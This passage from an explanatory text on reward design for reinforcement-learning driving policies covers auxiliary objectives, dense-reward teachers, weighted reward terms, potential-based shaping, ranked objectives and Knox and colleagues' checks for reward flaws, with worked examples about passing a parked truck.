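It can still bias the policy, because training now optimises the sum of two objectives instead of the return alone. Unlike potential-based shaping, it doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same. Suppose the car is almost past the truck when it meets oncoming traffic. The added objective favours braking, although speeding up and returning to the lane might be safer. The bias probably shrinks as collisions become rare, since the advantage then tends to be small, but it isn't guaranteed to disappear.

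RAD's reported ratios for 337 unseen test scenes correspond to about 30 collisions with PPO and all four auxiliary objectives, and 84 with PPO but no auxiliary objectives. Imitation alone led to about 77, so the sparse penalties brought no clear benefit without the auxiliary objectives. The auxiliary objectives without PPO led to about 63, so combining them with PPO worked best.

None of RAD's nine metrics measures progress along the route, so a policy that avoided collisions by driving too slowly could still score well. The other road users replayed recorded paths, so they did not react to the car.

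### A dense reward for the teacher only

A simulator knows exactly where the lane is and how far the car has come, which makes it easy to compute a dense reward. The risk is that the policy learns to satisfy that reward instead of driving well. Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, tried to use the dense reward without exposing the final policy to it:

1. A teacher trains in CARLA on a dense reward with terms for lane position, heading, speed, stalling, collisions and progress. Besides a policy, it learns a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after an action.
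2. The researchers freeze the teacher and start a new student, which sees the same kind of images. The student's only reward is 1 for completing the task without a collision.
3. As the student drives, both world models process the same images and actions. Training penalises differences between the student's internal states and predictions and the teacher's.
4. The student's policy practises on 15-step sequences that its own world model generates, with the sparse reward as its only objective.

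The student can take its description of the road from the teacher's world model without adopting the teacher's priorities, because it never copies the teacher's actions or predictions of the return. This description can be useful because the world model had to predict the dense reward, which encourages it to track things like lane position and progress. The student still has to complete the task at least once before its model can learn what earns the reward.

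Khanzada and Kwon tested two tasks, lane following and overtaking. Each episode allowed up to 1,000 decisions at ten a second, as in the 1 km drive. They also tested *hindsight experience replay*, which stores extra copies of a drive and treats places the car reached as its goals. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Training method | Lane following, training routes | Lane following, unseen routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, unseen routes |
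| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense reward (teacher) | 69.5 | 40.3 | 95.3 | 0.2 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse reward with hindsight replay | 66.3 | 45.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Sparse reward with teacher's world model | 92.5 | 49.5 | 93.2 | 6.2 |

On unseen lane-following routes, the student's success rate was 9 percentage points higher than the teacher's, a relative increase of about 23 percent. In overtaking, it was 27 times as high, but only because the teacher almost never succeeded. The student had learned to overtake on the training routes, but it still failed in 94 percent of the unseen overtaking episodes and averaged 27 collisions per kilometre.

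Hindsight replay needed no teacher and came within 4 percentage points of the student on unseen lane-following routes, but its policy crossed lane markings more than twice as often. Combining hindsight replay with the teacher's world model reduced success to under 2 percent, for unclear reasons.

The tests were also easy compared with city traffic. The lane-following roads had no other traffic, and the overtaking task had a single scripted car. Each task used one town, and each method had three training runs. The student benefited from the teacher's training as well as its own, so the comparison doesn't show what the teacher could have achieved with that extra training. Khanzada and Kwon announce a comparison with students that copy the teacher's policy, but their result tables don't include one, so it is uncertain whether passing on only the world model is better than passing on the policy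 too.

### Choosing an aid

If demonstrations are available, pretraining on them is the natural first step because it leaves the objective unchanged. If the reward doesn't include progress or arrival, the policy may gradually learn to stop unless the engineer keeps some imitation during reinforcement learning or adds a small progress term.

If the goals can move, a distance curriculum takes little effort and needs no human data. The engineer should move the goal closer again after failures and adjust the time limit to the distance. If recorded scenes fix the goals, selecting scenes that the policy solves about half the time serves the same purpose. Hindsight replay is another option, but it requires an algorithm that can learn from stored drives, which standard PPO does not do.

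**If the simulator's internal state is available**, the engineer can use auxiliary objectives or a dense-reward teacher. Auxiliary objectives are suitable when the right correction is obvious, such as steering away from a wall. A dense-reward teacher is more suitable when the engineer can write a reward that teaches driving but doesn't trust it as the final objective. This method requires a second training run and has the least evidence supporting it of the methods here.

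The engineer can also combine these aids. For the 1 km drive, they could pretrain the policy on recordings, then train it on drives that start just before the truck, and move the start further back as its success rate rises.

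## Writing a dense reward: terms, weights and hints

Delavari and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 papers on CARLA, list sparse rewards among the field's persistent challenges. When curricula, demonstrations and extra training objectives aren't enough, the engineer can make the reward itself dense, usually by adding up several terms that each score one aspect of driving at every step. The engineer then has to decide what each term measures, how much it counts, and whether it describes something people want or is only a hint about how to get it.

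### The usual terms

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The table below divides them more finely. Most of its formulas come from a reward that the same group designed a year later and described in full in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025).

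| Term | Typical formula | What it stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress | distance covered along the route ÷ the most the car could cover in one step | Getting to the destination |
| Speed | −(difference from desired speed ÷ desired speed) | Keeping up with traffic without speeding |
| Lane position | −(distance from lane centre ÷ lane width) | Driving predictably |
| Heading | −(angle between car and road ÷ 10°), but never below −1 | Not drifting out of the lane |
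| Distance to others | −1 ÷ time to collision, if that time is below a threshold | Avoiding near misses |
| Comfort | −(average of acceleration, jerk and steering rate, each divided by its maximum) | A smooth ride |
| Collision | −(0.5 + 0.5 × speed ÷ maximum speed) | Harm to people and property |

**Progress and speed.** Abouelazm and colleagues' review cites eight papers that reward speed as a proxy for progress and five that reward distance travelled, but only one that measures distance along the road to the destination. A separate speed term needs a desired speed, and five of the reviewed papers use a fixed one, such as the speed limit. If the desired speed is fixed, a car that waits 30 seconds at a red light loses a full point, before weighting, at each of 300 decisions.

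**Lane position and heading.** The two terms overlap, but the heading term reacts sooner. A car at 10 m/s that points 10° away from the road's direction drifts sideways at 1.7 m/s, so it incurs the full heading penalty before it has moved far from the centre. Delavari and colleagues found that lane deviation is among the most common evaluation metrics, so a policy trained on lane offset will tend to score well in evaluation whether or not its passengers are better off.

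**Distance to others.** Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed or direction. A car approaching the parked truck at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 2 seconds when it is 20 m away, which gives a penalty of 0.5. At 5 m, the time falls to half a second and the penalty rises to 2. The review prefers this measure to plain distance because cars can be close together without danger, as in a queue at a red light.

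Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 reward instead compares the gap with a safe clearance, calculated for a worst case in which the car accelerates as hard as it can for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then brakes rather gently. With their settings, a car at 10 m/s needs 20.7 m of clearance behind the parked truck, but 14.4 m behind a car moving at the same speed, because that car also takes some distance to stop. The penalty is 1 when the vehicles touch and falls almost to zero at the full clearance.

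**Comfort** is the term that designers most often forget. The review lists nine papers that leave it out. Including it may not change much, depending on the maximum values in the formula. The 2025 reward divides jerk by a maximum value, which is the largest acceleration (8 m/s²) divided by the time between decisions. At ten decisions a second, that maximum is 80 m/s³, about twenty times the limit of 4.13 m/s³ in Autoware's documentation. After weighting, a jerk at Autoware's limit would lower the reward by about 0.001 per decision, compared with up to 1 for progress.

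**Collision.** Twelve of the reviewed papers use a fixed penalty. Under the formula in the table, the penalty rises steadily from 0.5 for a crash at almost no speed to 1 for a crash at full speed, so braking reduces the penalty even when the car can't avoid a crash. Another version grows with the square of the speed, as the energy of an impact does.

### Paying the car to match a computed ideal

Several of these terms need a target, and a fixed target is wrong as soon as the situation changes. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2020) had rules compute a new target at every step. As Knox and colleagues set out their reward, it is

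r = (1 − |v − v\*| / 40) − 0.5 × e / 2 − 0.5 × h

where v is the car's speed in km/h, v\* is the desired speed, and e is the distance in metres from a planned path. The heading error h reaches its maximum of 1 at 10° on straight stretches and 25° in turns. The simulator sets v\* from the traffic lights and obstacles, whose state it knows exactly. The episode ends, with a further −1, if the car strays more than 2 m from the path, hits something or runs a red light. It also ends if the car stands still without a red light or an obstacle to justify it.

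This design removes the conflict between progress and stopping. At a red light the desired speed is 0, so a stationary car earns 1 per decision, as much as one driving at the desired speed on an open road. Credit assignment is also easy, because the reward immediately compares the car's state with the desired state. Roach (2021), a CARLA policy built to teach other policies by example, adopted the design.

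The rules also limit how well the car can learn to drive. Suppose they set the desired speed to 0 behind any obstacle and run the planned path down the middle of the lane. The car then earns 1 per decision for as long as it waits behind the parked truck. If it pulls out by 2 m, it loses 0.5 per decision for the whole manoeuvre, and driving on afterwards earns no more than waiting did. If it pulls out further, the episode ends. Passing therefore always earns less than waiting, however long the car trains.

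To add a rule that plans a path around parked vehicles, the engineer would have to specify how to judge gaps in the oncoming traffic, which the policy was supposed to learn.

Training a policy is useful even if the rules can already drive, because the rules depend on information that only the simulator has, and the trained policy can drive without it. Knox and colleagues call the reward "somewhat supervisory", and it does resemble imitation learning with a program as the demonstrator.

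### Outcomes that resist a formula

An engineer who wants to reward outcomes instead of rule-following still has to define those outcomes. Knox and colleagues tried to define three and had difficulty with each.

They began with progress, measured as the share of the route covered since the last step. These shares add up to 1 over a successful drive, but a good service and a bad one can have the same average total. For example, one taxi service might always drop its passengers exactly halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but almost anyone would prefer the second, because a passenger whose trip is cancelled is still at home instead of stranded halfway.

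Every metre earns the same credit, but a better measure would depend on what the passenger can do where the car stops. Knox and colleagues suspect that a drop-off is usually worth least when it is far from both the start and the destination. Its value also depends on the purpose of the trip. A passenger going to a drugstore loses much more by stopping short if they need urgent medication than if they want a snack. This information usually isn't available to the car, though passengers could volunteer that a trip is important.

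Obeying the law is hard to express as a single number, even though the law sets penalties. They come as fines, hours lost to police and courts, and occasionally time in prison, with no obvious way to convert between them. They also leave out the harm to other people, and if the engineer adds it, the collision term may already count some of it. Someone also has to encode the traffic law of every region where the car drives.

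Passenger experience is the least defined of the three. When a car brakes for a red light safely but later than its passenger would have, the passenger doesn't know for a moment whether the car has detected the light. Acceleration and jerk are zero during that moment, so a comfort term doesn't capture the passenger's fright. Neither does a time-to-collision term, unless a vehicle is waiting at the light. Ratings after the ride might capture it, but people report their own experience unreliably and tire of surveys. Knox and colleagues suggest that whether passengers use the service again might be more informative, though that signal would be extremely sparse.

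### Money as a common unit

Even with three well-defined outcomes, the engineer has to add them together. Knox and colleagues propose expressing each in money, so the sum needs no weights. The reward for a drive would be the change in expected net profit for everyone the drive affects, including people outside the car.

Some of the conversions already exist. Government agencies use a *value of statistical life* to price small changes in the risk of death, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million risk of a death costs $11.60. Suppose pulling out around the truck now instead of waiting for the next gap saves 30 seconds, and the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. The time saved is worth 17 cents, so pulling out is justified only if it adds less than about a one-in-70-million chance of a death. The engineer can use this conversion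 to justify a particular crash penalty, which is rarely possible with hand-picked weights.

Other outcomes are harder to price. The engineer could estimate what people would pay to avoid a fright or a near miss, but the answers would vary with the person and their income, and some of the people affected, such as a cyclist next to the car, aren't customers.

A financial reward could also be correct but too sparse to learn from, unless the engineer replaces actual deaths with estimates of risk. If the most important cost is a one-in-70-million event, the policy will almost never experience it in training, and when it does, the huge penalty will outweigh everything else in the batch. Knox and colleagues know of no one who has trained a driving policy with a financial reward, although money has been the unit of reward in reinforcement learning for stock trading and tax collection.

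### How weights conflict at the parked truck

Because the reward terms have no common unit, most engineers combine them in a weighted sum, and many find the weights by trial and error. A review by Abouelazm and colleagues cites 13 papers that simply add the terms and nine that tune the weights by hand.

Suppose the reward deducts 0.1 points per metre of lane offset at every decision. To pass the truck, the car has to be 2 m off centre for 40 decisions, so it loses 0.1 × 2 × 40 = 8 points, whereas it loses none by waiting in the lane. The car therefore waits forever if it would earn less than 8 points on the rest of the route. If the truck is at the 800 m mark, and the car earns 0.001 points per metre and 1 point for arriving, it would earn only 1.2 points on the rest of the route.

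The penalty also distorts how the car passes. If the car slows to half speed next to the truck, as a careful driver might, it spends twice as long off centre and loses 16 points. It can reduce the loss by driving faster or closer to the truck. Raising the decision rate to 20 a second doubles the penalty for the same manoeuvre, while the reward for arriving stays the same.

Raising the reward for progress can get the car past the truck, but the same weights also make it reckless. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical recent sum: 1 point per metre of progress, a small bonus for speed, a penalty equal to the lane offset divided by the lane width, and −40 for a crash. In a lane 3.5 m wide, the car would lose about 23 points by passing the truck and gain 200 for the remaining 200 m, so it would learn to pass.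 But without discounting, it would still gain on average by pulling out if it crashed on four attempts out of five, because a success earns a net 177 points and a crash loses only 40. Li and colleagues trained on multi-lane roads with moderate traffic, where this situation may never have come up.

The result can be very sensitive to the size of a single penalty. In *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) trained policies on two-way streets where the car sometimes had to enter the oncoming lane or a cycle lane to overtake. With a constant penalty of 1.0 for being in those lanes, the car completed 82 percent of its test drives but hardly overtook. Lowering the penalty to 0.1 reduced the completion rate to 29.5 percent.

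Liu and colleagues solved this with a penalty that is fairly small for a short visit to the wrong lane and grows the longer the car stays. Before weighting, it is 0.1x + 0.9, where x is the number of decisions the car has spent in the wrong lane, up to a cap. With this penalty, the policy completed 83 percent of drives and was 9 percent faster than with the constant penalty of 1.0. Because the reward now depends on the past, they gave the policy images from the last three time steps.

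They also tried a penalty for leaving the lane the navigation system recommends. Success rose slightly, to 85.5 percent, but the car was slower because it missed chances to overtake.

Liu and colleagues gave no reward for arriving. They argue that such a reward is unnecessary because they already penalize everything that could prevent arrival. Adding +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for missing it changed the success rate from 83 to 82.5 percent, a difference too small to show whether an arrival reward helps.

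Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 reward makes the choice of weights more systematic. It scales each term to a common range, then sets the weights by rank. Progress and collision risk have a weight of 1, speed and lane position share a weight of 0.25, and comfort has a weight of 0.0625. Rulebooks, a ranking method that inspired the design, often put progress last, but doing so here could teach the car to stay parked. The reward has no penalty for running out of time, so the car can wait for a gap.

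The researchers trained three policies on CARLA intersections without traffic lights, each with more reward terms than the last. The table gives the results on unseen intersections in the heaviest traffic.

| Terms in the reward | Success | Collision | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress and traffic rules | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Also speed, lane position and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0% |
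| Also risk | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

All three rewards included the penalties for crashing and leaving the road. The speed, lane and comfort terms kept the car on the road but did not reduce collisions in heavy traffic. The risk term prevented many collisions, but some cars then left the road, presumably to keep their distance from others.

Weights that work in a short scene may also fail on a long drive. Under this reward, the penalty for a crash is at most 50 points, and a car at full speed earns 1 point per decision for progress. After 50 decisions at full speed, it has earned enough to offset the largest crash penalty. A crash also loses the car any reward it would have earned later, but near the end of a long drive little of that reward remains.

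### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

The lane penalty causes trouble because it is a hint rather than an outcome. Knox and colleagues explain the difference with the cost of fuel, which is a real outcome. Penalising fuel use could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but if the weights are right, a crash counts for far more than the fuel, so the car accelerates anyway. Optimising a real outcome can make another outcome worse but not the drive as a whole, while optimising a hint can make the whole drive worse.

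Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a kind of hint that can't. The engineer chooses a *potential* Φ, a score for each state, such as the share of the route completed. At every step, the learner receives this extra reward:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The car gains when it moves to a state with a higher score and loses when it moves to one with a lower score. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards add up to

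(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Over a drive of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted total is γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the potential is zero at the end of every drive, only −Φ(first state) remains, which the policy can't affect. Every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies don't change.

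The potential has to be zero at the end of a drive, however it ends. If the potential is the share of the route completed and there is no discounting, a car that crashes at the truck, 800 m into the drive, has collected 0.8 in extra reward. Setting the final potential to zero takes the 0.8 back at the moment of the crash, leaving a total of −1, the outcome reward. If the engineer forgets this, a drive that ends in this crash totals −0.2, while one that arrives totals 2. If every crash happens at the truck, driving then beats staying parked once the car arrives on more than about 9 percent of its drives, instead of 50 percent. The potential also has to be zero at a time limit that counts as the end of the drive, or a car that waits behind the truck until time runs out keeps its 0.8.

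Potentials also close a well-known loophole, in which a car collects reward by driving in circles. Suppose the reward gives 0.001 per metre driven in any direction. A car that circles a 50 m block at 10 m/s earns 0.05 per lap. After 20 laps it has earned as much as it would for driving the whole 1 km route, and it can continue indefinitely. With a potential, a lap earns nothing if there is no discounting, because the car ends in the state where it started and the potential is the same. With γ = 0.999 and a potential of 0.5, the car loses about 0.024 on each lap of 50 decisions.

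The lane-offset penalty can't be written as a potential. Two cars on an empty road could start in the same state and reach the same end state 40 decisions later, with one staying in the centre of the lane and the other spending most of the time 2 m to the side. Any potential would give both cars the same total, because the total depends only on the start and end states and the number of steps. The lane penalty would subtract almost 8 from the second car's total and nothing from the first's.

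To keep the hint, an engineer can turn lane offset into a potential, for example Φ = −0.1 × offset. The car then loses 0.2 when it moves 2 m out to pass the truck and regains 0.2 when it returns to its lane, so it still has an incentive to return.

The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA used a reward close to this. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the car loses 2 × the *change* in the share of its body that overlaps the oncoming lane, so it loses 2 points when it moves fully into that lane and gets them back when it leaves. But the formula omits the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the 2 points that come back after 40 decisions are worth only 1.34 at the moment of pulling out, so the car still loses 0.66 points by passing. In the potential-based version, the car also gets 0.02 for each decision it spends in the oncoming lane, which exactly offsets that loss.

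The guarantee preserves the ranking of bad policies as well as good ones, so parking still has a higher return than a policy that crashes too often for driving to be worthwhile. A potential can only help the learner find a better driving policy sooner. In Wiewiora's analysis (2003), it has the same effect as starting the learner's estimates of future return at Φ instead of zero. Learning therefore speeds up when Φ is a good guess at those returns, but can slow down when it is a bad one.

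For the same reason, an engineer can't use a potential to encode a preference. If passengers dislike jerk, the engineer wants the best policy to change, so the jerk penalty belongs in the outcome reward. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the outcome reward and the hints as separate functions. They also describe a simpler way to make a hint safe, which is to fade it out during training until only the outcome reward remains.

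### Ranking objectives instead of weighting them

People usually put safety first rather than trade it for a certain amount of comfort. Censi and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into the *rulebook*, a set of rules with an order of priority. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend it in their review as an alternative to weights. A planner scores each possible action by how badly it violates each rule, and a lower rule matters only when actions tie on the higher ones. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, unlike a strict first-to-last list.

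Planners can check rules directly, but a reinforcement learner works with noisy estimates of future return. Two actions almost never have exactly equal estimates, so the top-ranked objective would decide nearly every choice. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that the car might give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance and end up standing still.

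Their method treats small differences as ties. It builds on *distributional* reinforcement learning, in which the network predicts the whole range of returns that an action might lead to, instead of only the average. To choose an action, the method works as follows:

1. For each objective, the network predicts a distribution of returns for every available action.
2. The method builds an ideal distribution from the best value that any action reaches at each point of the range, from the worst cases to the best. It scores each action by how close it comes to this ideal.
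3. Starting with the most important objective, it discards actions that score clearly worse than another. If two scores differ by less than a set tolerance, both actions stay in, and the next objective decides between them.
4. The car picks at random from the actions that are left.

Training applies the same filter, so the network doesn't learn to value progress that depends on an unsafe action. The order was safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

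The researchers again used CARLA intersections without traffic lights and repeated each training run three times. The comparison policies either trained on a weighted sum of the same terms or learned each objective separately and averaged the estimates. One comparison policy, the ensemble, had as many output heads as the ranked method, to check that the gain didn't come from a larger network.

| Method | Success, medium traffic | Collision, medium traffic | Success, heavy traffic | Collision, heavy traffic |
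| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 73.7% | 24.8% | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Weighted sum, ensemble | 70.4% | 27.2% | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| Separate objectives, averaged | 59.4% | 40.3% | 39.1% | 60.4% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3% | 21.7% | 45.5% | 51.2% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6% | 17.5% | 63.7% | 35.3% |

Ranking helped most in heavy traffic, where the objectives conflict most often. Separate estimates alone didn't help, since averaging them gave the worst results in the table. But the ranked method also has a tolerance to tune. At 0.4, its success rate in heavy traffic was barely higher than the plain weighted sum's and lower than the ensemble's.

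The order can also be wrong. Lane keeping ranks above progress here, so at the parked truck the method would discard pulling out before considering progress, unless the difference in lane keeping fell within the tolerance. Putting progress above lane keeping would get the car past the truck, but it would also let the car cut corners whenever that saved time. The engineer needs an exception for blocked lanes. Abouelazm and colleagues cite an earlier rulebook-based reward by Bogdoll and colleagues that takes the situation into account and did better in scenes where the car has to break a rule, but someone still has to think of each exception in advance.

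## Checking a reward before and after training

An engineer can find many faults in a reward by examining it before training, but others appear only once a policy has learned to exploit them. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks that cover both stages and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. The journal version appeared in 2023, but the 19 publications date from 2017 to 2020.

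### The eight checks

| Check | When | Question to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Before training | Does any term reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, without a guarantee that this is harmless? |
| 2. Preference order | Before | Does a drive that people agree is worse earn a higher return? |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Before | How often can the car crash before parking earns more than driving? |
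| 4. Loopholes | After | Does the trained policy do something undesirable because it pays? |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Before | Does the reward leave out something people care about? |
| 6. Redundant terms | Before | Do two terms measure the same outcome? |
| 7. Trial and error | During | Did the engineer tune the reward until the policy looked good? |
| 8. Incomplete description | Before | Are the reward, discount factor, step length and end conditions all written down? |

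Failing one of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault. Failing one of the last four is a warning.

On the first check, 13 of the 19 publications clearly used shaping, and another two arguably did. Their rewards encouraged the car to stay near the lane centre, overtake, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. One penalized it for having its turn signal on. Such hints can do harm. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

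Knox and colleagues examined ten of the publications in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none of them separated the hints from the outcome reward or discussed whether the hints left the best policies unchanged, as potential-based shaping does. Only one discussed the hints' side effects. Its policies failed to take the best line through corners in a racing game, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

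The engineer can find missing outcomes by comparing the reward with a list of outcomes that matter in driving. Knox and colleagues suggest progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. If the reward omits an outcome, the policy will let it get worse by any amount for a tiny gain in an outcome the reward includes.

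Redundant terms are harder to remove. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, but the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. The engineer has to split the collision penalty into parts and delete only the part for damage to the car.

No one can calculate a return without the details covered by the last check, and only one of the ten publications gave all of them.

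### Comparing a crash with a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone prefers the car that stays parked. The check adds up the rewards without discounting because it concerns what the engineer asked for, whereas the discount factor is usually there to help the learner.

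Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, as collisions seemed to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than parking.

The table shows five of the nine rewards, with returns estimated by Knox and colleagues. One is from the original CARLA paper, and another is from Toromanoff and colleagues. The third is from *CIRL* (2018), which combined imitation with reinforcement learning in CARLA. The other two are a 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues for intersections with a blocked view and the reward from *LeTS-Drive* (2019) for driving slowly through crowds.

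| Reward | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the appendix prints −516, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The results that follow from it require −2,342.)

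The CARLA reward gives the car 1 point per metre. For a collision, it deducts at most 0.00002 points for the damage and another 2 points if the car ends up in the wrong lane. A car that crashes after 500 m therefore keeps almost all of the 500 points it has earned.

These estimates depend on assumptions, such as a 1 km route where the publication doesn't give a length. One of the seven rewards was for the racing game, where crashing matters less. But the margins are so wide that other reasonable assumptions would hardly change the order.

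Suppose the reward for the 1 km drive gives 0.1 points per metre of progress, or 100 for the whole route. With a crash penalty of 10, a car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 10 = 40 points and a parked car gets 0, so the reward fails the check. With a penalty of 60, the car that crashes gets 50 − 60 = −10 points, and the reward passes.

Another term can undo this. If the engineer adds a penalty of 0.01 per decision to make the car hurry, and the drive ends after 200 seconds, the parked car gets −20. The car that crashes after 50 seconds gets −15, which is again the higher total.

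### How many crashes the reward accepts

Passing the second check only means that the reward prefers parking to a certain crash. Real driving is a gamble, so the third check asks how good the odds must be. If a car completes its drive with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and parking are equally good when

return for parking = p × return for arriving + (1 − p) × return for crashing

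With a crash penalty of 60 and no time penalty, this becomes 0 = 100p − 10(1 − p), so p = 1/11. Driving therefore breaks even at ten crashes for every successful drive. For each crash, the car covers 0.5 km before crashing plus a tenth of a 1 km successful drive, so the break-even rate is one crash per 0.6 km.

If a parked car gets 0 points and every kilometre driven earns the same number of points, driving scores the same as staying parked when the points earned between crashes equal the penalty for a crash. At 100 points per kilometre and a penalty of 60, this happens at an average of one crash every 0.6 km.

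Of the nine rewards, only those of LeTS-Drive and Isele and colleagues passed the second check, and both did badly on the third. A policy could crash once every 0.11 km and still be acceptable under Isele and colleagues' reward, or once every 1.02 km under LeTS-Drive's. Knox and colleagues estimated that legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash roughly once every 2,000 km, so even the LeTS-Drive reward would allow crashes about 2,000 times as often. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of the drunk teenagers.

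The comparison is rough because the LeTS-Drive car moved through crowds at about walking speed on maps 40 m across, where there are far more hazards per kilometre than on a road. But the difference is a factor of 2,000, so a large gap could remain even after allowing for this.

The sparse reward of +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing passes the second check. On the third, a car can crash on half of all trips, as calculated earlier, before its average reward falls below zero. That is one crash per 1.5 km.

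Newer rewards are no stricter. The following table applies the shortcut to three of them, ignoring their smaller terms. The first is Li and colleagues' 2026 reward, described earlier. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026) gives 0.25 for each waypoint and a crash penalty that grows with speed. A car driving at the speed limit reaches a waypoint about every five seconds. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 points for completing a route and deducts 1 for a collision.

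| Reward | Points for 1 km | Crash penalty | Accepts one crash per |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 km |
| *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, at 36 km/h with the largest penalty | 5 | 2 | 0.4 km |
| Jaeger and colleagues, on a 1 km route | 100 | 1 | 0.01 km |

The check by Knox and colleagues compares driving with parking. Even if driving with one crash every 10 m scores as well as parking, the car doesn't learn to crash that often, because a competent policy is mostly choosing between finishing the drive and crashing. In Jaeger and colleagues' training, a collision ends the drive, so the car also loses the points it could still have earned, and a policy that can drive safely earns more by doing so. They kept the collision penalty small so that a beginner wouldn't be penalized for setting off.

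The accepted crash rate matters when the car can't finish without taking a risk. When the car is stuck behind the truck at the 800 m mark, the remaining 200 m are worth 20 points. If it must either pull out now or wait forever, a crash penalty of 1 makes pulling out worthwhile unless the crash risk exceeds 95 percent. With a penalty of 60, the limit is 25 percent. When the risk is below the limit, the policy will pull out unless it has learned to expect a safer gap.

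### Why not simply raise the penalty?

If the engineer will accept only one crash per million kilometres, the penalty has to be about 100 million points, compared with 100 points for completing the route. The car at the truck would then pull out only if the risk of a crash was below one in 5 million.

The objection is that no policy could learn to drive from a reward that gives 100 points per kilometre and subtracts 100 million for a crash. A beginner that crashes every 100 m earns only 10 points before each crash. Even a good policy that crashes once in 100,000 km loses an average of 1,000 points per kilometre while earning 100, so both policies can raise their return by learning not to move.

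Knox and colleagues reply that the engineer should separate the task from the training method. The outcome reward should have the real-world penalty from the start and never change. During training, the learner receives a version with a much smaller penalty, which rises to the true value as the policy improves. They also suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well.

On the example route, the shortcut gives a limit for each stage. The penalty must stay below 100 points for every kilometre the policy currently drives between crashes:

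- 10 points for a policy that crashes every 100 m
- 10,000 points for one that crashes every 100 km
- 100 million points for one that crashes every million kilometres

MILER's schedule for raising penalties follows elapsed training instead, so the penalty could overtake the policy.

The last stages would be slow because the policy would crash only once every million kilometres on average, and it would need many crashes to learn what caused them. At 10 m/s, a million kilometres is a billion decisions, or about 43 minutes of simulation at PufferDrive's 390,000 steps a second. Knox and colleagues proposed the method without testing it. They leave it to future work to show that policies can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks.

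### Tuning by trial and error

Engineers usually write the reward as a weighted sum, train a policy, watch it drive, change the weights and repeat until the driving looks right. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had done this.

Adjusting a reward through trials catches obvious mistakes, but it also fits the reward to the conditions of those trials. A reward tuned with one algorithm may fail with another, which makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. Knox and colleagues suspect that engineers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial policies, which gives it more time to learn to exploit loopholes that did not show up in the trials.

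Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), tested how serious this is. They first surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 percent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Then they ran experiments in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, where an agent has to eat as often as possible over 200 steps. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty.

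The true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. This can serve directly as a sparse reward, but many algorithms learn faster if the reward is also higher when the agent isn't thirsty. Each reward in the experiments had four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried nine values for each number and removed combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 rewards.

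They trained agents on these rewards with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the return of each action, and varied one setting at a time. The discount factor was 0.99, 0.8 or 0.5, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 0.05 or 0.25. On a larger grid, they also compared PPO with two other algorithms.

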